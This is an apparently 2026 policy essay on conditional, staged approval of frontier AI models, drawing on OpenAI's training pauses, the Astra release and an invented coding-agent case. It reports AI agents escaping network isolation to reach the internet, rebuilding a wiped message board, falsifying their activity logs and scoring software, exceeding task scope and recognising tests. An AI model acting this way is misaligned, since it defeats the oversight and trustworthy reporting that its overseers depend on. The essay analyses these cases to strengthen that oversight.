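The announcement on 18 August described the two-week pause as already over. Accounts of the reason for it differ somewhat. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says the company used the time to harden its training systems. Most likely, the attack and Astra's test results both contributed.

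OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High capability level. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but it applied the stricter rule anyway. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet tighter security requirements, and that a significant number of research tasks were still waiting eleven days later.

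This is the best evidence that the gates have some effect. OpenAI accepted delay and expense because of a doubt, though it could have waited for proof. The policy also specified in advance what would follow from a Critical finding, so nobody had to work out a response while a valuable model went unused.

### Releasing Astra with its strongest functions held back

OpenAI confirmed in a post on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded in the same post that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

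OpenAI released Astra that month with limits on its use. A small group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned that this version would sometimes block legitimate tasks by mistake.

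This limits both who can use the tool and how they can use it, which is sensible for a tool that helps attackers as well as defenders. In a staged device trial, the FDA names the evidence a sponsor must produce before it can enrol more patients, but OpenAI announced that access would expand without saying in the post what it had to learn from the testers first. If the date arrives and nothing terrible has happened, the company may find it hard to justify waiting.

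In support of the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers would also face classifiers and account checks.

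The other result came from tests modelled on the July attack. These gave a model a task that was too hard, to see whether it would try to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, but this is little evidence of how it would behave outside a test if it recognised that it was being tested.

### The September pause and the model OpenAI did not release

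On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, a pause of 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

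The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If this alert had the highest priority, they took about five times as long as they should have. The Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that would have helped only if somebody had given the order sooner. Most of the delay on 20 September came between staff noticing the behaviour and deciding to act on it. OpenAI could shorten this delay by having the software stop the task first and letting a person restart it. It says it now does this when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

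The incident also casts doubt on how well OpenAI had checked its August work. The company had designed its network controls so that a single compromise would not give access to the internet, and it restarted its largest run only after adding new requirements. Three weeks later, one configuration error let a model get out of its environment. This suggests that someone had accepted the environment as secure without testing it thoroughly enough. It does not prove that OpenAI restarted the large run too early, because the affected task may have been separate from that run.

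OpenAI's preparations for the October restart were better in this respect. The company added blocking at two independent layers and had teams of its own agents try to break out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. These findings show that the system could fail the test, but they cannot show how many flaws remain.

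In late September, OpenAI also shelved the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised scope, so evidence about one version is a poor basis for approving another, even when the two share a name.

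Refusing approval was easier than it would have been for a finished reactor, because OpenAI already had Astra on sale and could reuse much of the work in a later model. Even so, a developer that gives up a planned product because of its own test results has an approval process that can stop a product.

### What came before each step and what could wait

OpenAI did not publish a list of pre-start and post-start conditions, but its posts and the reporting on them allow a rough reconstruction.

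| Step | Due before it | Left until later |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting some research after the July attack | A limited, more secure way to run code, and a check of each task | Moving the remaining tasks to stronger isolation |
| Restarting the largest run on 28 August | New safety and security requirements for its training environment | Some smaller experiments, and a revision of the Preparedness Framework |
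| Releasing Astra in September | Refusal training, protection against misuse and live monitoring | Wider access to advanced cyber functions, and fewer mistaken interruptions |
| Resuming training on 1 October | No internet access, extra blocking and repairs to the flaws found in testing | Outside verification of some other repairs |

Most of this is in a sensible order, with the controls needed to contain a model in place before it ran, while work that mainly affected convenience could come later. The last entry is the weakest. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not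 verified the repairs.

OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but only OpenAI has confirmed this, and it had an interest in passing. Letting the same reviewers return and test the old weaknesses again would be much less disruptive than another pause.

### Outside assessors with limited access

OpenAI has begun to bring in outside organisations for longer periods. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

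Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

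Apollo cannot publish something it learned from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to report that. This is a reasonable compromise to protect trade secrets, but it could keep engineers' private doubts, the most useful kind of warning, out of the reports.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation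 with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Von Arx has the stronger argument about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues could do little useful work. The assessments are still worth having, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses in an earlier pilot. But OpenAI's leadership still decides whether a model moves to the next stage, and the assessors' role is to advise and publish.

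### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers also keep the decision inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the three policies as they stood that year. Anthropic planned to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a Google DeepMind model reached an alert threshold, it would trigger a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council would review and approve.

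Requiring a safety case is useful because it gives reviewers something to challenge, but it restricts development only if the model has to wait when the case fails. Anthropic weakened its obligation to wait in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company can still choose to pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it recently delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

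A voluntary delay and a prior commitment can both lead to the same six-week pause. They differ when waiting would hurt the company, because a company that promised to stop can continue only by publicly breaking or rewriting its promise, while one that made no such promise is free to carry on. One argument against pausing is that it may do little for the public if less careful developers keep going. That argument has some weight in a race between a few companies, but each of them can use it, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

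### What the law requires before and after release

Laws in California and the European Union mostly require developers of frontier models to write down how they manage severe risks, follow that process and report serious incidents. Neither jurisdiction requires developers to get regulatory approval before release.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in both California and the EU. In California, it is the document required by the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In the EU, it is the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk. It also records why it considers the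 risk acceptable and the foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning might stop being valid. Recording those circumstances could be very useful, because a later reviewer can use them to decide when to reopen the decision.

These laws rely heavily on what each company writes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, notes that new legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold developers accountable. A regulator can then punish a company for breaking its own rules, but has less basis to act if the company wrote weak rules or recently weakened them.

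They also concentrate on models that people outside the company can use. OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases that involve a model getting around oversight. But the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and a check just before release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident.

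After release, the authorities have more power. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that do not comply. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports his claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit may eventually change a company's behavior, but it is far slower than withholding a permit, and the state has to prove its case while the models stay in use.

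OpenAI has proposed something closer to a permit. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that set limits on how capable models may become. Each developer would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a limit. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

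The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Until outsiders can take the measurement themselves, they would depend on a developer to report that it had reached the point where it must stop.

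## Whether conditional approval suits AI systems

When an AI developer pauses a training run or holds back a release, it is setting conditions for itself. An outside approver could set them instead, provided that conditional approval suits the technology. DOE's example of a missing fire barrier, with someone on patrol until the contractor installs it, has the five things the method needs:

1. An identified gap: reviewers know that the barrier is missing.
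2. Bounded harm in the meantime: the facility holds a limited amount of material, so DOE can estimate the worst fire.
3. A temporary control of known effect: people have long experience of how well patrols find fires.
4. A deadline: the contractor must install the barrier by a set date.
5. An approver able to withdraw permission: DOE can order the work to stop.

A frontier AI model may meet all five requirements in one use and hardly any in another.

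### Naming the gap

Nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do wrong. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, and warn that relying on one may create false confidence about severe failures that are hard to predict. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that it may be impossible to find every possible harm in advance for base models, the general models on which other companies build products.

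One reply is to approve each use separately. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that an approver decide whether a particular AI system may operate in a particular place, for a particular purpose and under stated conditions. This suits a narrow use such as summarising discharge notes in a hospital. It is much less useful for a public chatbot, whose purpose depends on what each user types, so the approver would have to rely instead on a small first stage.

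The same proposal would score each deployment on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. Such a score is safe to use only if a high mark for auditability cannot offset a severe risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have not settled how to combine a model's separate risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

### Models that recognise a test

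Some of the evidence used to close a named gap may be misleading. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 100 during real work but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it never recognises a test, 300 test tasks have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, only about 30 tasks are informative, and the chance falls to 26 per cent. An approver who saw 300 clean results would calculate an upper bound of 1 per cent on the sabotage rate, but the 30 informative tasks only support a bound of 9.5 per cent.

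Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work, as OpenAI does. This probably lowers the share of tests that a model recognises, but nobody can measure that share reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. An approver should therefore not treat a condition about a model's aims as met only because tests found no problems. It is safer to require controls that would still work if the model misbehaved.

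### How much harm an open gap can do

Limiting the number of users works well for faults whose harm grows with use. Suppose an AI assistant wrongly deletes a file once in 10,000 sessions, and the developer has 30 days to repair the fault. If 50 people each run 20 sessions a day, we would expect about three deletions before the deadline. If the public runs a million sessions a day, we would expect about 3,000.

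A cap on users helps much less if a single session could cause a disaster. It can also mislead the approver about rare faults, because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) and so tends to have the same faults.

Two hypothetical fleets each have a million copies of an AI system. In the first, every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. In the second, all the copies fail together on one day in a million. Both fleets average one failure a day. During a 300-day trial, the first fleet would have about 300 failures, which somebody would notice. The second would have a 99.97 per cent chance of no failures, and an approver who treated its copies as independent would then think it almost perfectly safe.

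The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) warns that when many businesses build on one model, it could become a single point of failure for all of them. Copies of a model receive different instructions from different users, so a first stage with varied users and tasks can expose more shared faults than a larger stage in which everyone does the same work. The approver should also look for events that could affect all the copies at once, such as an update or a popular web page with hidden instructions. Businesses that depend on the model need another way to keep working if it fails.

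### Misuse and misaligned behaviour

Misuse requires someone who wants to do harm and has access to the model, so restricting access is a direct way to limit it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use the most capable models only through hosted services or access agreements, with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke permission. Each use could then be traced to someone. Stolen accounts and dishonest customers would remain a problem, but most would-be attackers would never reach the model.

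Selecting users carefully does little to prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 without any person directing the individual steps. The agents were running in the company's own training and evaluations, so identity checks on customers would not have stopped them. To address this risk, the approver has to limit what the model itself can access and change.

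| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and a list of approved users | Keep out most would-be attackers | Little |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Stops casual attempts, but skilled attackers may get through | Little, because the model may do harm that nobody requested |
| No internet access and no passwords | Stops the model attacking other systems but not giving harmful advice | Large, as long as the isolation holds |
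| Logs that the model cannot alter | Help the developer to trace and ban a culprit | Reveal misbehaviour if someone reads them in time |

A developer that meets a condition about misuse may have made almost no progress on misalignment. An approver should therefore ask for separate evidence on each, even when the developer presents one set of safeguards for both.

### Temporary controls that may stop working

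An AI safeguard can lose much of its effect overnight if somebody finds a way around it and publishes the method, whereas a fire watch is about as effective next week as it is today. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. They also report that methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model mostly suppress the knowledge, which users can bring back with clever prompts or further training.

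Monitoring reduces harm only if someone understands the warning and acts on it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

Some temporary controls are easier to rely on than others. International safety standards rank protections built into a design above guards, and guards above instructions. For an AI agent, withholding a password is better than telling the agent not to use it, because engineers can check whether the agent has the password, and the protection does not depend on whether the agent follows instructions. An approver could accept isolation as a compensatory measure after testers had tried hard to break out and failed, and treat refusal training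 only as a supplement.

The approver should also allow for a control working less well in use than it did in tests. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to include a safety margin for this, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. If a monitor caught 95 per cent of attacks in tests, an approver might assume that it will catch only 80 per cent in use and restrict access accordingly. That assumption quadruples the expected number of missed attacks.

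### Deadlines for a system that keeps changing

A developer may replace a model before the deadline for repairing it. Each replacement also weakens the evidence behind earlier decisions. If each monthly update has a 5 per cent chance of undoing a safeguard, the chance that at least one of twelve updates does so is 46 per cent.

The approver could forbid changes until the developer has met every condition, but that would also delay urgent repairs. The FDA's change control plans are a compromise in which the manufacturer and the agency agree in advance on the changes and the tests. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cassidy's draft bill would also let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. Both approaches are easier to apply to medical software than to a general-purpose model, because the FDA knows what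 the software is for.

Some researchers want developers to update the safety case itself whenever new evidence arrives, an approach they call a dynamic safety case. This would help with stale evidence, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists serious obstacles, including the volume of live data, the computing effort of revising the argument, and a lack of common standards. Even with automatic updates, someone still has to read the revised case, decide whether any new risk is acceptable, and be able to stop the system.

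Reviewers may not keep up with new releases. If a developer releases a version every 30 days and the only qualified team needs 45 days to review one, the team can finish eight reviews a year while the developer releases twelve versions. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". They want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next major step. They acknowledge that these times don't measure a model's safety, since a long review can be poor and a short one excellent.

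The rule about the next step is the most useful part of conditional approval, because it slows development whenever reviews fall behind. The developer could try to evade it by calling a major change minor, so the approver needs to define what counts as a new version.

### Where "before use" begins

ONR's rule that controls must be in place before the risk arises is easy to apply at a nuclear power station, where the main risk begins when the fuel arrives. A frontier model can become dangerous during training, so CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that governments should act before developers create such systems. It adds that if a model keeps learning after release, its original safety tests may no longer apply.

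The most detailed plan for earlier approval is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the FAA's method of certifying aircraft and draws on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's work on the FDA. It would work as follows:

1. Before a training run above a set amount of computing, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model and the timetable, forecasts how the model's abilities will grow, and agrees on safety and security measures that the regulator can verify.
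2. During training, the regulator monitors the run and specifies what the finished model must satisfy. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may deploy it and what safety work must continue afterwards.

A regulator deciding on the first step has no model to test, much as the NRC has no reactor to test when it grants a construction permit. The regulator can still inspect the barriers around the training run, require pauses to measure the model's abilities, and stop the run if those abilities have grown much faster than forecast.

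The plan's own list of challenges includes two weaknesses. The amount of computing may be a poor guide to danger, so the threshold could miss a risky model or catch a harmless one. A developer might also secretly use an unapproved model internally. Inspectors and whistleblower protection would help with the second problem, but a better threshold needs research that nobody has finished.

Developers could adopt a simpler version of staged approval themselves. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes that they produce a safety case at least three times: before deciding on further development, before internal use and before external release. They would not develop or deploy the system further until the case showed it was safe.

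The main objection, which Pistillo reports, is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that developers have less than a 20 per cent chance of writing safety cases that give high assurance. Greenblatt also thinks developers are unlikely to pause if they fail. Pistillo replies that even imperfect cases help people examine a decision, and that the duty to act on them could be introduced gradually. The first point is sound, but the second concedes too much, because without a duty to stop, a developer can move to the next stage even if its safety case is inadequate.

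### Who can withdraw permission

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer within minutes, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the law to compel developers and hosting sites to restrict or retire a harmful model, but a hosting site can delete only its own copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place an outside supervisor.

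Open models can still be approved in stages if publication comes last. The developer could first offer the model through a hosted service, and publish the weights only after meeting every condition that matters to safety. Success in the hosted stage would not be enough, because other people can retrain a downloaded model. Before publication, testers should therefore try to remove the model's safeguards and assess the most dangerous version they can produce. Thieves could also take the weights before any release, so *Certified Safe* puts security checks before training.

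A less technical problem with hosted models is that the people who can stop them usually work for the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that let the chief executive and another company officer make the final decision on whether a model was safely below a danger threshold. They would tell the board and the company's trust before going ahead, but the policy's wording did not require either body to agree.

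Developers have some reason to keep the decision, because they know their systems best and outsiders may misjudge them. This supports giving reviewers better access, but it does not justify letting a company that needs the revenue waive its own conditions, as Challenger's booster manager could. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund. The supervisor could stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents operating outside isolation. The arrangement would begin as a contract and later become law.

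Conditional approval also depends on the regulator using its power to stop a system. The same authors point out that Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

American proposals differ mainly in who would have to prove what. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits to confirm that certain models meet the applicable standards before release. A developer without evidence that its model meets them would have to delay the release.

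Anthropic's draft bill would let the developer proceed unless the government persuaded a judge to intervene. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal court to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

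That could be a useful emergency power, but it is a poor way to enforce a condition. A developer might miss a deadline for better monitoring without creating a danger that the government could prove in court. The bill would require outside evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, which would help only if they had recognised one. A voluntary scheme would be weaker still. Hess (2026) wrote in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that the government was close to finishing such a scheme for reviews before release, but that it remained unclear how the scheme would define a frontier model and even whether it would be voluntary.

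### Drug-style approval and its critics

For a 2023 paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts about using the FDA as a model for regulating AI. It concluded that general-purpose models were at least as complex as the highest-risk medical devices the FDA regulates, and more novel. It recommended one approval for the base model, in which developers would bear the burden of proof, and another for high-risk products built on it.

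Each approval could catch problems the other misses. A health regulator checking a diagnostic product might not notice that the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid, and the regulator of the base model might not know how nurses would use the diagnosis. But approval of the base model has to account for a long list of possible uses. For that reason, the AI Now Institute thought the FDA's method fits finished products better. For base models, it suggested borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system.

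The AI Now Institute found one strong reason for approval before sale. The FDA has the most influence then, because a company cannot earn anything from a drug until the agency approves it. That influence drops once the drug is on the market, as the long withdrawal of Makena showed. Requiring approval also makes companies produce evidence they might otherwise never collect, including evidence that the product works. AI regulators have paid much less attention to benefits, which makes it hard to judge how much the public loses when approval takes longer.

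Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay can do harm, as the case of Keytruda shows, but that is a better argument against blanket refusal than against conditional approval, which exists partly to let useful work begin sooner.

The cost of compliance is a harder problem, since it could drive out small developers and leave the market to a few large ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This makes sense for faults that do more harm as use grows, but not for a model that could help one user make a biological weapon.

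Approving AI systems well would also be expensive for the government. Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and a budget of £90 million a year when the institute made the comparison, and the institute thought a European AI agency would need far more. An underfunded agency would have to rely on developers for expertise, which would weaken the independence that justified creating it.

Conditional approval suits a hosted model with a stated use, where mistakes are reversible and an outsider can stop the model. It is a bad fit for publishing powerful weights, or for training a dangerous model behind untested barriers. Most decisions about frontier models fall between these cases, so an approver has to sort the findings one at a time.

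### Six findings about an invented coding agent

In this invented example, a developer has trained an AI agent in isolation to read a company's code, find faults and propose repairs. The developer now wants to open the agent to 200 of its own engineers, then to 300 identified companies in a limited public release, and then to anyone who pays. It also wants to publish the weights. An independent approver with the power to stop each step has six open findings.

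| Finding | Decision | What would end the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Testers removed the safeguards from a copy of the weights in one afternoon | Refuse publication of the weights | The approver gives no permission |
| The agent can edit its own activity log | Repair before internal use | A missing or altered entry |
| The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised a third of its tests | Limit its actions before internal use | An attempt to get around the limits |
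| It copies passwords into error reports once in 2,000 tasks | Repair before public release | One real password in a report |
| Testers got help attacking other people's software in 4 per cent of attempts | Improve safeguards before wider access | One confirmed attack through a customer's account |
| The developer has not decided which tests to repeat after an update | Decide before the next model version | A new version without the approver's consent |

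The approver refuses to let the developer publish the weights because nobody could recall them once they were published, whatever deadline the approver set. The hosted agent can still go ahead because the developer can switch it off.

The log has to be secure before internal use begins because most of the evidence for later steps will come from it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered the software that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. The developer must move the log to a separate system and show that testers with the agent's permissions cannot change it.

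The agent can recognise tests, and no accepted method would show how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. There is no obvious date by which this gap in the safety case could be closed, so the approver limits what the agent can do. The agent works on a copy of the code without internet access, and an engineer must approve every change. To test this control, the developer plants 60 harmful changes among the ordinary ones. If the engineers catch them all, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 5 per cent, although the agent might hide a harmful change better than the developer did. The limits continue after public release. The developer also keeps planting harmful changes, because engineers may become less careful as they come to trust the agent.

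Fixing the password fault can wait until public release because the developer's engineers will use copies of the code with dummy passwords. If each engineer runs ten tasks a day, they should see about one harmless leak a day between them, which will help them find the cause. If customers ran 100,000 tasks a day, the agent would leak about 50 real passwords daily. Even if a repaired agent completed 60,000 tasks without a leak, its leak rate could still be as high as one in 20,000 tasks, or five a day. The developer should instead redesign the agent so that it never receives a password and separate software logs in for it.

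Using the agent to help with attacks is a form of misuse, so restricting access gives the developer some time. The developer can check the identity of 300 companies and confine the agent to code that each company has shown it owns. Those checks will be much weaker once anyone can sign up under a false name, and a safeguard that fails in 4 per cent of attempts offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. The approver should set the required failure rate now, before the developer announces a date for wider access.

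The list of tests can wait until the next version because leaving it out does no harm while the model stays the same. If an urgent security repair cannot wait for the full list, the approver could allow the repair after a short set of tests agreed in advance.

When a trigger occurs, software should cut off the agent immediately, and the developer should restart it only with the approver's consent. A strict trigger, such as a single leaked password, will sometimes stop useful work over a minor fault. Before public release, the developer should therefore confirm that each customer can manage without the agent for several days.
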